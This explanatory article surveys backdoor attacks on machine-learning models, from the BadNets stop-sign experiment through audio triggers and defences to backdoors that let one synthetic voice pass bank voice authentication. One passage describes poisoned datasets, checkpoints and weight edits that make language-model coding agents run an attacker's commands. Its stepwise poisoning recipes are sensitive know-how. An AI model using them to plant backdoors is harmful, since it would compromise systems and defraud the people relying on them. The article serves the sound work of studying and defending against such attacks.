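# Backdoor attacks beyond images: audio models, chip-design tools and radio signal classifiers

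## What is a backdoor attack, and how does it work on images?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker interferes with a machine-learning model's training so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers first studied the attack on images, where the trigger might be a coloured square in the corner of a picture or a certain pair of sunglasses on a face. Later work extended it to models that process sound, machine-learning tools for designing computer chips, and classifiers of radio signals. Some papers call it a "Trojan attack".

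The attack is hard to notice because people usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. None of those examples contains the trigger, so a backdoored model scores about as well as a clean one.

### The stop-sign experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example of a backdoor attack on images. The target was a neural network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset held 8,612 American images, each with a box drawn around the sign.

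1. Choose a trigger and a target label, which is the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and the target label was "speed limit".
2. Stamp the trigger on copies of some training images. Gu and colleagues pasted the square onto stop signs digitally and used the box around each sign to scale it. They could not tilt it to match the sign, because the dataset did not record the angle.
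3. Change the labels of the stamped copies from "stop" to "speed limit" and add them to the training set.
4. Train the network on the enlarged set.
5. Once the network is in use, show it a stop sign with a yellow square.

On ordinary images, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger, at 94.2% and 93.7% respectively. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

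These triggers were digital, meaning the attacker added them to data that a camera had already recorded. Gu and colleagues also tried a physical trigger, one that exists in the world and has to pass through a sensor. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test of one sign in one photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it would work from other distances or in poor light.

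Ordinary training can produce a backdoor because it adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error over the whole training set, without separating false labels from true ones. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" is one more example to fit, and the square is the easiest feature to fit it with. The traffic-sign network had spare capacity, which the backdoor used. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (the network's basic computing units) that became active only when the trigger was present.

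### Notation and a worked example

Let *D* be a training set of pairs (*x*, *y*), each an input and its true label. Write *A*(*x*) for the input after the attacker has added the trigger, *t* for the target label, and *p* for the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker altered. In the stop-sign attack, poisoning a pair (*x*, *y*) means turning it into (*A*(*x*), *t*). A model *f* trained on the result has a working backdoor if *f*(*x*) = *y* for nearly as many ordinary inputs as before, and *f*(*A*(*x*)) = *t* for nearly all inputs with the trigger. For images, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, write the trigger function pixel by pixel:

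*A*(*x*) = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*

Here *Δ* contains the trigger's colours, and the mask *m* gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The trigger replaces the original pixel where *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged where *m* is 0.

Two percentages describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output.

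Suppose a training set holds 500 stop signs and 500 speed-limit signs, and an attacker adds 100 copies of stop signs, stamped with the yellow square and labeled "speed limit". The poisoning rate is 9.1% of all 1,100 images, 10% of the 1,000 clean ones, or 16.7% of the 600 that now have the target label. Published papers use all three denominators, so a percentage means little without its denominator. The test set has 200 clean signs, half of them stop signs. A model trained only on the clean images classifies 180 correctly, or 90%. The backdoored model classifies 178 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 89%. When the attacker adds the yellow square to the 100 stop signs in the test set, the backdoored model classifies 93 of them as speed-limit signs, an attack success rate of 93%. Running the clean model on the same 100 stamped images gives a baseline. If it misreads 5 of them, the backdoor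 accounts for the difference between 5% and 93%.

Real attacks on images often do better than this. Gu and colleagues found that their attack on handwritten digits succeeded when only 10% of the training images were poisoned, though they reported no poisoning rate for the stop-sign test. Wang and colleagues repeated the method on four image tasks, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training inputs with a white square that covered about 1% of the picture. The attack success rate was above 97% on every task, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

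### Neighbouring attacks, and the question of labels

An adversarial example also makes a classifier go wrong, but the model itself was trained honestly. The attacker computes a small change to an input that pushes it across a decision boundary. The change usually works only on that one image, although researchers have also found single perturbations that fool a model on many images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has altered the model beforehand and can therefore choose almost any trigger, including one that looks harmless. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because neural networks are meant to treat particular visual features in special ways.

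Backdoor attacks also differ from the older kind of data poisoning, which just makes a model worse. An attacker who corrupts enough training data can ruin a spam filter or a classifier's accuracy on one class, and anyone who tests the model will notice. Security researchers call this an attack on availability. A backdoor attack is an attack on integrity, because the system keeps running, still does well on tests, and gives wrong outputs only where the attacker wants them.

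The stop-sign attack used dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered samples carry false labels. A person who looks through the data may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, every label is true. The attacker adds yellow squares only to speed-limit signs and keeps their correct labels. During training, the model learns to treat the square as extra evidence for "speed limit", and the attacker later puts it on a stop sign. This kind of attack needs a stronger trigger, because the model can already predict the label from the genuine features of a speed-limit sign and so relies less on the square. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) presented an attack without false labels on convolutional networks, the most common type in image recognition, and researchers have since used clean-label attacks against models that check chip layouts.

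### How an attacker gets in

Some attackers can only contribute data. They put altered samples into a public or crowdsourced dataset and wait for somebody to train a model on it. They may not know what sort of model it will be. Poisoned data alone can create a strong backdoor. When Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg repeated an earlier attack on face recognition in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), they added sunglasses to the faces of 180 of the 1,283 people in a dataset and relabelled them all as one target person. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was 97.8%.

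An attacker who controls the training has much more freedom. Training is expensive, so a company may send its data and a description of the network to a cloud provider and accept the trained network if its accuracy is high enough. A dishonest provider can add as many poisoned samples as it likes, change the training settings or write some of the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues needed a little of this freedom in some of their digit experiments, where training converged only after they changed the step size and batch size.

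Other attackers supply a finished model. Developers often download one and retrain only its last layers for their own task, and a backdoor can survive that. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger, while a network derived from a clean American model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. This modest effect grew when they multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before handing the model over. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. They also examined a popular online collection of such models in 2017 and found 22 entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a download. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of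 the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

Work that Microsoft published in November 2026 indicates that these supply routes are still exposed, now for language models that run commands on a computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, used no training, which stretches the usual definition of a backdoor attack. They used 23 example runs to edit the weights of seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final feed-forward block of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then issued the attacker's command in 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger. The attack worked less often on a larger model, succeeding in 51.0% of such runs with 23 examples and 83.7%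 with about 2,400.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has so far not seen real attackers use the weight-editing method. It also reports that a compromised account or storage system would be enough to attempt the attack, even against a model that a firm built itself. AI agents that inspected the weights without a clean copy for comparison caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the untouched ones. Reliable detection needs the original weights, which many users of a downloaded model will not have.

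### Three defences developed for images

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger. The defender needs the model and some clean, correctly labelled images. For each possible label *t*, an optimisation procedure searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign *t* to nearly every image, by minimising

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*A*(*x*))) + λ · |*m*|

over the mask *m* and the colours *Δ*. The first term measures how far the model's output is from *t*, the second measures the size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between them. Turning every picture into a given class normally takes a large change. If the model has a backdoor, a small patch is enough for the target label, and that label stands out from the rest. The method flagged all six backdoored models in the original experiments and none of the clean ones, although in one face-recognition model it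 also flagged 23 innocent labels.

According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse's search can get stuck and miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find, and in a clean class it can find a "trigger" that is just a picture of the class, such as the outline of an aeroplane. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind have a more basic problem, because they assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the input and fail when it is something like a change in the style of the whole image. Researchers still test new attacks against Neural Cleanse, including *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), whose backdoor is planted in a pretrained image model and becomes active only after fine-tuning.

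Fine-pruning relies on the observation that backdoors use neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the model, removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to drop, and then fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on clean data. Fine-tuning alone barely changes the dormant neurons, because clean data doesn't activate them. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it and puts the backdoor in neurons that the model also needs for clean inputs, but fine-tuning changes those neurons. On a network that recognises spoken digits, Liu and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5% with fine-tuning alone and to 2% with both steps. On traffic signs, where they counted any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, fine-pruning reduced the rate from 99.1% to 28.8%. They tested only convolutional networks, and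 Wang and colleagues found that the method quickly reduced the accuracy of one of their own traffic-sign models.

In activation clustering, the defender runs the training samples through the trained model, records the activity of its last hidden layer for each one, reduces those records to a few dimensions and clusters the samples within each label. The model assigns the speed-limit label to genuine speed-limit signs because of their shape and numerals, and to poisoned stop signs because of the yellow square, so the two should form separate clusters. The method requires the training data, which rules it out for most downloaded models. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) applied this idea from computer vision to radio, where the trigger was a phase shift.

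The formula for *A*(*x*) puts no limits on *m* or *Δ*, so an attacker can change almost any pixel to any colour and still have a valid image. Other kinds of data are more constrained. A sound trigger played aloud must still work after a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone have altered it. A chip layout must pass a design rule check, an automatic test that its shapes obey the geometric rules of the manufacturing process. A radio signal reaches its receiver only after the transmitter's hardware and the air have altered it. What can an attacker still use as a trigger under these constraints, and will a defence that searches for a small patch of pixels find it?

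## What can serve as a trigger in sound?

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. The list of measurements is a waveform, and the number of measurements per second is its sampling rate. One second of speech at 16 kHz, the usual rate for speech recognition, is a list of 16,000 numbers. Most speech classifiers turn that list into something closer to a picture:

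1. Cut the waveform into short, overlapping windows. Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It*, used windows of 25 milliseconds and started a new one every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 100 windows per second of sound.
2. Use a Fourier transform to calculate how much energy each window contains at each frequency. Side by side, the results form a spectrogram, with time on one axis and frequency on the other.
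3. Add up the energy within a few dozen mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like the resolution of human hearing.
4. Take logarithms. Some models use the result, a log-mel spectrogram, as it is. For others a discrete cosine transform condenses each window into a short list of numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

On an image, the trigger replaced pixels. A loudspeaker can't replace anything. It adds sound to whatever is already in the room, so the simplest sound trigger is a sum:

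*A*(*x*)[*n*] = *x*[*n*] + α · *δ*[*n* − *k*]

Here *x*[*n*] is the *n*th number in the waveform, *δ* is the trigger's waveform, α sets its volume and *k* is the moment when it starts. An attacker with access to the data could also draw a pattern straight onto the spectrogram, like a square on a photograph. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, point out that adding such a pattern is hard once the model is in use. An attacker can usually get near the microphone but can't usually get into the software behind it.

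The oldest audio attack that either paper cites is *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), by Yingqi Liu and colleagues. They added background noise to recordings and retrained a model to recognise the result as a particular word. This may well be the first backdoor attack on an audio model, though both papers could have left out earlier ones.

### Tones that people cannot hear

Koffas and colleagues used a pure tone of 21 kHz as their trigger, which is above the human hearing limit of about 20 kHz. A recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate, so the tone can reach a model that takes audio sampled at 44.1 kHz, where the limit is 22.05 kHz, but not one that takes audio sampled at 16 kHz, where the limit is 8 kHz.

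Suppose a recorder samples the tone at 16 kHz anyway. It takes sample number *n* after *n*/16,000 seconds and gets

sin(2π · 21,000 · *n*/16,000) = sin(2π*n* + 2π · 5,000 · *n*/16,000) = sin(2π · 5,000 · *n*/16,000)

The term 2π*n* is a whole number of turns, so it doesn't change the sine, and the samples are identical to those of a 5 kHz tone, which people can hear. To avoid such false tones, recorders normally filter out everything above half the sampling rate before they sample, and that filter removes the trigger.

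Most research on sound triggers uses Speech Commands, a public dataset of people saying single words such as "left" or "stop" in clips of about one second. The clips are sampled at 16 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues had to resample them to 44.1 kHz before adding the tone. This makes the experiment somewhat artificial, because resampling creates no new sound above 8 kHz, so the tone was the only sound in that range. A network could probably learn it more easily there than in real 44.1 kHz recordings, which contain some noise at those frequencies.

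The experiments used one dataset of ten words (21,312 clips) and one of 30 words (58,252 clips) to train two convolutional networks and an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step. The target label was "off" for the ten-word dataset and "on" for the 30-word dataset. Long tones brought the attack success rate on the convolutional networks close to 100% with at most 80 poisoned clips, or 0.59% of the training clips for ten words and 0.21% for 30. A 20-millisecond tone needed about 200 poisoned clips. The LSTM was harder to attack, apparently because its attention layer, which weights each part of the clip, did not pick out such a short tone.

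In the ten-word task, the smaller convolutional network's clean accuracy was 90.13% without poisoning and 90.14% with 80 poisoned clips. The larger network's clean accuracy fell from 95.14% to 93.52% in the 30-word task, though its results varied a good deal between runs.

The shape of a short tone matters because it determines how many windows the tone overlaps. A continuous 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five windows, but if the attacker splits it into five 4-millisecond pulses spread over the one-second clip, it overlaps 10 to 15. On the smaller network, the split tone worked much better than the continuous one. A short continuous tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, because the spoken word is usually there. Position doesn't matter for a tone that lasts the full second, and the attacker has little reason to use a shorter one because nobody can hear the tone.

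Koffas and colleagues did not run a listening test, but they mention that a faint click can be audible at the start of the tone if the volume is too high. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023), Cai, Zhang and colleagues asked ten people to judge five clips from each of several attacks, and the listeners accepted every ultrasonic clip as natural. However, the tone is obvious on a spectrogram, and a filter that removes inaudibly high frequencies would also remove the trigger.

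Xin and colleagues tested a 21 kHz tone as a trigger on Speech Commands clips at their original 16 kHz sampling rate. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 14.58% on a convolutional network and 2.45% on an LSTM, roughly the 10% expected from guessing among ten words.

A trigger can also be inaudible because it is quiet. In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) optimised a trigger to work with different speech and starting times. It was at least 3.54 decibels below the background noise, so it had less than half the noise's power. In digital tests on wake words and speaker recognition, the attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time.

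### Rain, sirens and barking dogs

People also fail to notice sounds they expect to hear. Xin and colleagues mixed rain, a whistle or a bird call into clips of single words from a ten-word subset of Speech Commands. They did the same with a second dataset, in which the model has to identify 20 foods by the sound of someone eating them. They poisoned 5% of the training data, about 1,000 clips for Speech Commands, and made the trigger as long as the clip.

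For the spoken words, the attack success rate was between 99.2% and 99.9% on a convolutional network and between 96.1% and nearly 100% on an LSTM. The convolutional network's clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's 92.8%, while the LSTM lost up to 2.2 points. On the eating sounds, the success rate ranged from 96.8% to 99.8%. Random noise worked at least as well as rain or any of the other trigger sounds. Clean-label poisoning with rain succeeded more than 90% of the time on the convolutional network at a poisoning rate of 5%, but the LSTM needed a higher rate.

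Xin and colleagues argue that ordinary sounds attract no attention, but they did not test this on listeners. In a study by Cai and colleagues, listeners heard clips from another attack that uses environmental sounds and judged none of them natural. The two positions are compatible because these listeners heard a single word with another sound laid over it and had to say whether the clip sounded natural, which is close to what a person checking a dataset would do. People who hear such sounds in daily life, for example through an open kitchen window, are not checking them.

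Common sounds such as rain have another drawback, because they can trigger the backdoor when the attacker is not there. Xin and colleagues see this as a strength, since nobody needs to activate the backdoor, but they concede that a frequent sound makes it easier to discover. The owner of a voice assistant that misbehaves whenever someone showers, for example, will eventually report the fault.

An attacker can avoid such accidents by using a combination of sounds as the trigger, as Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) showed in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*. They attacked HuBERT, a general-purpose speech model that developers download and adapt to their own tasks, using a beep followed by a bark as the trigger. In a transcription system built on the backdoored model, the word error rate (roughly, the number of mistakes per hundred words) was 11.4% with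 neither sound, 11.9% with only the beep, 14.9% with only the bark and 12.5% with the bark before the beep. With the full trigger, it rose to 81.9%.

### Working at any moment

Xin and colleagues always started the trigger at the beginning of the clip. An attacker in a room doesn't know when somebody will start to speak, so a practical trigger has to work at any point in an utterance. In *Audio-Domain Position-Independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers* (2022), Cong Shi and colleagues used optimisation to find a short sound that works wherever it falls. When Cai and colleagues repeated the attack on Speech Commands with 1% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases across four types of network, and clean accuracy fell by up to two percentage points. The listeners judged none of the attack's clips natural, so the trigger was noticeable, at least in this version.

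The training that Yun and colleagues used shows how a trigger can become independent of position. For every poisoned recording they picked a random starting point, so *k* in the formula for *A*(*x*) kept changing. The timing then carries no information, and the model can only learn the sound itself. They mixed the trigger into many different recordings for the same reason. Each training batch held 32 clean recordings and the same 32 with the trigger, and training minimised

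*L* = κ · *L*<sub>back</sub> + *L*<sub>benign</sub>

The first term measures the distance between the model's internal representation of a recording with the trigger and a fixed vector of ones. This vector contains nothing about what was said or who said it, so a task built on it fails. The second term is close to the model's original training objective and keeps the model useful on clean speech. The weight κ was 1,000. There is no target label, because an attacker who publishes a general-purpose model does not know what others will use it for, so the attacker can spoil an output but not choose it.

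A siren, a bark, a flute and an oboe all worked as triggers, the siren slightly better than the rest. In a transcription test, the siren raised the backdoored model's word error rate from 11.4% to 98.4%, but a clean model's only from 11.4% to 14.4%. Tests of any audible trigger need this comparison with a clean model, because a loud enough noise will make any recogniser fail. But the attacker has to retrain the model, on about 115 hours of speech in this case, and persuade others to download it.

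### Pitch, timbre and rhythm

An attacker can also change the speech itself instead of adding a sound. One early attack ran speech through guitar effects. *Evil Operation* (2023), a paper on speaker recognition, notes that this changes the audio so much that listeners are very likely to detect it. Cai and colleagues looked for changes that sound more like ordinary variation between speakers.

The first trigger is a higher pitch. The attacker raises the voice by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by 2<sup>5/12</sup>, or about 1.33, then inserts a short, high-pitched signal in the loudest stretch of the clip, where the speech masks it. The loudest moment differs from clip to clip, so a defender who looks for the same snippet in the same place will not find it. The second trigger is timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch. A voice-conversion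 model turns the speaker's voice into that of a person the attacker has chosen, without changing the words.

Cai and colleagues poisoned 1% of the Speech Commands training data, with "left" as the target label, and tested four types of network. The pitch trigger succeeded in 90% to 97% of cases and the timbre trigger in 92% to nearly 100%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every test. The ten listeners each judged five clips per attack, and they accepted 49 of the 50 (98%) with the pitch trigger and all 50 with the timbre trigger. The test shows that the changes are not glaring, but it is too small to show whether listeners accept one trigger more often than the other, or either less often than clean speech.

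In a clean-label version, the attacker had to poison 9% of the samples, and average success fell to 81% for pitch and 73% for timbre. A model can also hold several timbre backdoors at once, each with its own target label. To keep the backdoors distinct, the researchers represented each candidate voice as a list of numbers and picked the voices furthest from one another. With three voices chosen this way, the attack succeeded 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 88% to 92% for three random voices.

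In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) object that a pitch tracker can measure the first of these changes, and that a speaker-verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person, can detect the second. They changed the speed of speech instead. Their method finds the voice in the spectrogram, then copies some of its time steps to stretch the word or merges neighbouring ones to shorten it. A neural network called a vocoder turns the altered spectrogram back into sound, and silence at both ends restores the clip's original length.

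Stretching a word to twice its length or squeezing it to half worked as a trigger in more than 99.9% of cases on four networks, using 150 to 200 poisoned clips from the first version of Speech Commands. Clean accuracy changed by 0.47 to 0.65 percentage points. The larger second version needed 250 to 300 poisoned clips, and clean accuracy fell by 1.04 to 1.52 points, compared with the 0.68 to 0.82 points Yao and colleagues measured for the timbre trigger on the same data. They also attacked models that recognise emotion in speech, where 150 to 250 poisoned clips gave success rates above 97%.

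The stealth tests for the rhythm trigger were all automated. An automatic score of speech quality, which usually runs from −0.5 to 4.5, was 2.43 for clean clips, 2.37 for stretched ones and 2.25 for squeezed ones. A speaker-verification system matched about 98% of the altered clips to the original speaker, and a transcription system made errors in only about 1% of the words. These results are good, but the tests were somewhat convenient, because a change of rhythm leaves the speaker and the words alone and checks of either will miss it. The tests did not include a check of speaking rate, the obvious counterpart to the pitch tracker. Such a check might well detect a word spoken at double speed.

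### Changing the voice for part of a word

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, also used timbre as the trigger, but converted the timbre of only part of each utterance to try to make the trigger harder to detect. Their method uses a self-supervised speech model, which has learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech to describe each short stretch of sound as a vector. The vector reflects both the speech sound and the speaker's voice.

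The attacker sorts the vectors of a clean clip into clusters, which correspond roughly to different speech sounds, and selects one cluster. For each vector in it, the attacker finds the most similar vectors in recordings of the target voice and replaces the original with their average. A vocoder then turns the result into sound. Most of the word stays in the speaker's own voice, but a few sounds take on the timbre of the target voice.

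The experiments used ten words from the second version of Speech Commands, about 65,000 clips, and four networks. With 350 to 450 poisoned clips (roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of the total), the attack succeeded in 97.5% to 99.1% of cases. Full voice conversion achieved about the same success with 50 fewer clips, so partial conversion puts the attacker at little disadvantage. The position of the converted part, whether at the beginning, middle or end, made no significant difference. Huang and colleagues say the clips sound natural to people but report no listening test, and they do not tabulate clean accuracy alongside these success rates.

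They also show what an attacker can gain by controlling the training. To plant several backdoors at once, they treat each as a separate task beside the genuine one. Let *g* be the gradient of the genuine task, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the weights, and *g*<sub>*k*</sub> the gradient of backdoor *k*. If the two conflict, meaning that *g*<sub>*k*</sub> · *g* is negative, they replace *g*<sub>*k*</sub> by

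*g*<sub>*k*</sub> − (*g*<sub>*k*</sub> · *g* / ‖*g*‖²) *g*

The subtraction removes the part of the backdoor's update that works against normal recognition. The researchers combined this with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly, and planted three backdoors with success rates of 98.2% to 99.7%. They could then add a fourth with 250 to 280 poisoned clips, fewer than a single backdoor needs in a fresh model.

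### Playing the trigger aloud

The success rates given so far are for digital triggers. When researchers played the triggers aloud, every attack with figures for both methods was weaker.

| Trigger | Digital | Over the air |
|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone, one second (Koffas and colleagues) | close to 100% | above 80% up to 1 m, in silence |
| Trigger quieter than background noise (Zhang and colleagues) | above 98.2% | above 81.0% |
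| Raised pitch with short signal (Cai and colleagues) | 93% on average | 53% on average |
| Converted voice (Cai and colleagues) | 97% on average | 80% on average |
| Siren (Yun and colleagues; word error rate) | 99.9% | 82.7% |

Koffas and colleagues put a backdoored model into an Android app that recognises ten words and ran it on an inexpensive phone. The figure in the table is for home-cinema speakers. When they used a laptop instead, the tone worked reliably only with the phone right next to it, and only when nobody was speaking, because the tone was weaker than a normal voice. An attacker with a laptop could therefore make the app report a word that nobody had said, but could not turn one spoken word into another. Koffas and colleagues expect stronger equipment to do better.

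Cai and colleagues attribute the pitch trigger's fall in success rate to the recording device, a smartphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, which may not have captured the high-pitched signal. In another experiment, they left that signal out digitally, and the raised pitch alone activated the backdoor in 65% of cases on one network, compared with 96% for the full trigger. Losing the signal could therefore account for most of the fall.

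These tests played the complete altered clip. Pitch, timbre and rhythm are properties of the speech itself, so a loudspeaker in the room can't change them while someone else is talking. The attacker has to supply the speech or alter it on its way to the model. This gains little against a device that recognises commands, since anyone who can play a whole clip to it can play the word "left". Such triggers make more sense against a system that identifies who is speaking.

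Yun and colleagues came closest to a real attack. They played the speech from one loudspeaker and the siren from another on the opposite side of the microphone, each one metre away. They had done nothing in training to prepare the trigger for playback in a room. The siren alone gave a clean model a word error rate of 24.8% under the same conditions, so the backdoor accounts for about 58 of the 82.7 percentage points. The siren was about as loud as the speech, so a listener would certainly have heard it, and the disguise works only if nobody finds a siren odd.

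Xin and colleagues instead recorded their poisoned training clips in the physical world, with people speaking while cicadas sang. The attack success rate remained high, which suggests that an attacker can also handle a room's distortions by including them in the training data.

### Loudness, length and the number of poisoned clips

A faint or short trigger is harder to notice but harder for the model to learn, though the attacker can partly compensate by poisoning more data. Xin and colleagues had more than 85% success with rain at a tenth of its full volume, and nearly 100% at eight tenths. A tenth of a second of rain was enough for over 90%. Cai and colleagues tested pitch changes without the extra signal on an LSTM. A change of one semitone worked 5% of the time and a change of seven worked 86% of the time, but at seven the voice begins to sound distorted. When Yao and colleagues stretched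 a word by a fifth, the attack succeeded 11% of the time with 50 poisoned clips and 87% with 200.

Each family of triggers gets around this trade-off differently. An ultrasonic tone can last the whole clip because nobody hears it, but it requires a high sampling rate and a loudspeaker strong enough to compete with speech. A siren can be loud because it has an innocent explanation, and it can still be recorded at a 16 kHz sampling rate. A converted voice affects the whole utterance without adding any sound, but it requires control over the speech.

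The exact percentages are less reliable than these general tendencies, because so many of them come from tests on the same one-second words. A 0.1-second trigger fills a tenth of such a clip but only 1/300 of a 30-second recording. The models usually choose between 10 or 30 words, and Koffas and colleagues discarded clips that were too short, as did Xin and colleagues. Results for the same attack also differ between laboratories. On ten words from Speech Commands, the ultrasonic trigger succeeded in 97% to 99% of cases for Cai and colleagues, 94% to 96% for Yao and colleagues, and 2% to 15% for Xin and colleagues. The sampling rate explains the low rates reported by Xin and colleagues, so any result for this trigger on these words depends on how the researchers resampled the clips.

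Yun and colleagues provide the broadest evidence from outside keyword recognition. They adapted their backdoored model to nine tasks, including speaker identification, emotion recognition and speech translation. On every task, its performance on clean recordings stayed close to that of the original model, and the siren lowered it significantly.

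## How can a backdoor let a stranger pass voice authentication?

Speaker-recognition systems work out who is speaking, regardless of what they say. In closed-set identification, the system picks one person from a fixed list. In verification, somebody claims an identity, for example on the phone to a bank, and the system accepts or rejects the claim. Open-set identification combines the two by finding the closest match on the list and rejecting the speaker if the match is too poor.

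Verification has three stages:

1. Training. A network *f* learns to turn a recording into a vector, often of a few hundred numbers. Training pulls recordings of the same person together and pushes different people apart.
2. Enrolment. A new customer records a few sentences *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the system stores the average of their vectors as a voiceprint, *v* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>).
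3. Verification. A caller says something new, *x*, and the system accepts the claim if *s*(*f*(*x*), *v*) > *T*.

Here *s* is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Raising the threshold *T* keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers. Researchers therefore report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where these two kinds of mistake are equally common. Like clean accuracy for a classifier, it measures how well the system works on ordinary inputs.

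### Why the stop-sign recipe fails

The attack on stop signs needed a target label, but an attacker targeting a bank's voice authentication has no such label to give the poisoned samples, because customers enrol after training and most never appeared in the training data. Face verification has the same problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a backdoor that lets one face pass as anybody's, but that attacker controls the whole training process.

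An attacker could try adding the same trigger to recordings of every speaker in the training set, so that the network learns to associate it with all of them. This is difficult because a trigger can only resemble everyone if the network also makes people resemble each other, and training is meant to make their voiceprints differ. If all vectors are scaled to length 1 and the trigger's average similarity to the voiceprints is *a*, the average voiceprint has a length of at least *a*. In a large group, the average similarity between two people's voiceprints is therefore at least about *a*².

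*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two networks and two datasets. In three of the four tests, the system accepted the trigger as the voice of at most 2.5% of enrolled speakers. In the fourth, it accepted the trigger for 99.5% of them, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which would make the system nearly useless.

### A different trigger for each group of voices

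Zhai and colleagues got better results by grouping the speakers. They ran the training recordings through an existing clean network, averaged the resulting vectors for each speaker and sorted the speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices. They then poisoned 15% of each cluster's data with a trigger, a faint tone at a different frequency for each cluster. A future customer will probably sound like the people in one of the clusters, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn and needs only one to pass.

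On the first network, the attack worked for 63.5% of enrolments with TIMIT, a set of clean recordings of read sentences, and 52.0% with VoxCeleb, a noisier set taken from online videos. On the second network, it worked for 47.3% and 45.0%, respectively. Networks without the backdoor accepted one of the tones in at most 4.0% of cases. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three tests and by 4.4 points in the fourth.

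The attacker must be able to alter the whole training set, but does not control the training or know anything about the customers. Playing 20 tones is a serious weakness of the attack, since a bank can block a caller after a few failed attempts. The method may also depend on small datasets. Zhai and colleagues trained on a few hundred speakers, but clustering did not work when Fortier, Joshi and colleagues tried it on 5,994 speakers in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025).

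### One trigger close to the average voice

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, calculated that an attack with 40 six-second triggers would take four minutes, and designed one that needs a single trigger of about three seconds:

1. Run public recordings through a substitute model and calculate the average vector *c*<sub>*j*</sub> of each speaker *j*.
2. Find the vector *e* with the smallest average distance ‖*e* − *c*<sub>*j*</sub>‖ to all of them.
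3. Use a speech generator to produce an ordinary sentence, such as "my voice is my password", in a voice that has this vector.
4. Add the sentence to every speaker's recordings, under that speaker's name, until it makes up 15% of each person's audio. Publish the dataset and wait for a company to train on it.

A trigger in the middle of the voices is closest to the speakers overall, so it disturbs their voiceprints as little as possible. The attacker needs no recording of any customer and no knowledge of the company's model.

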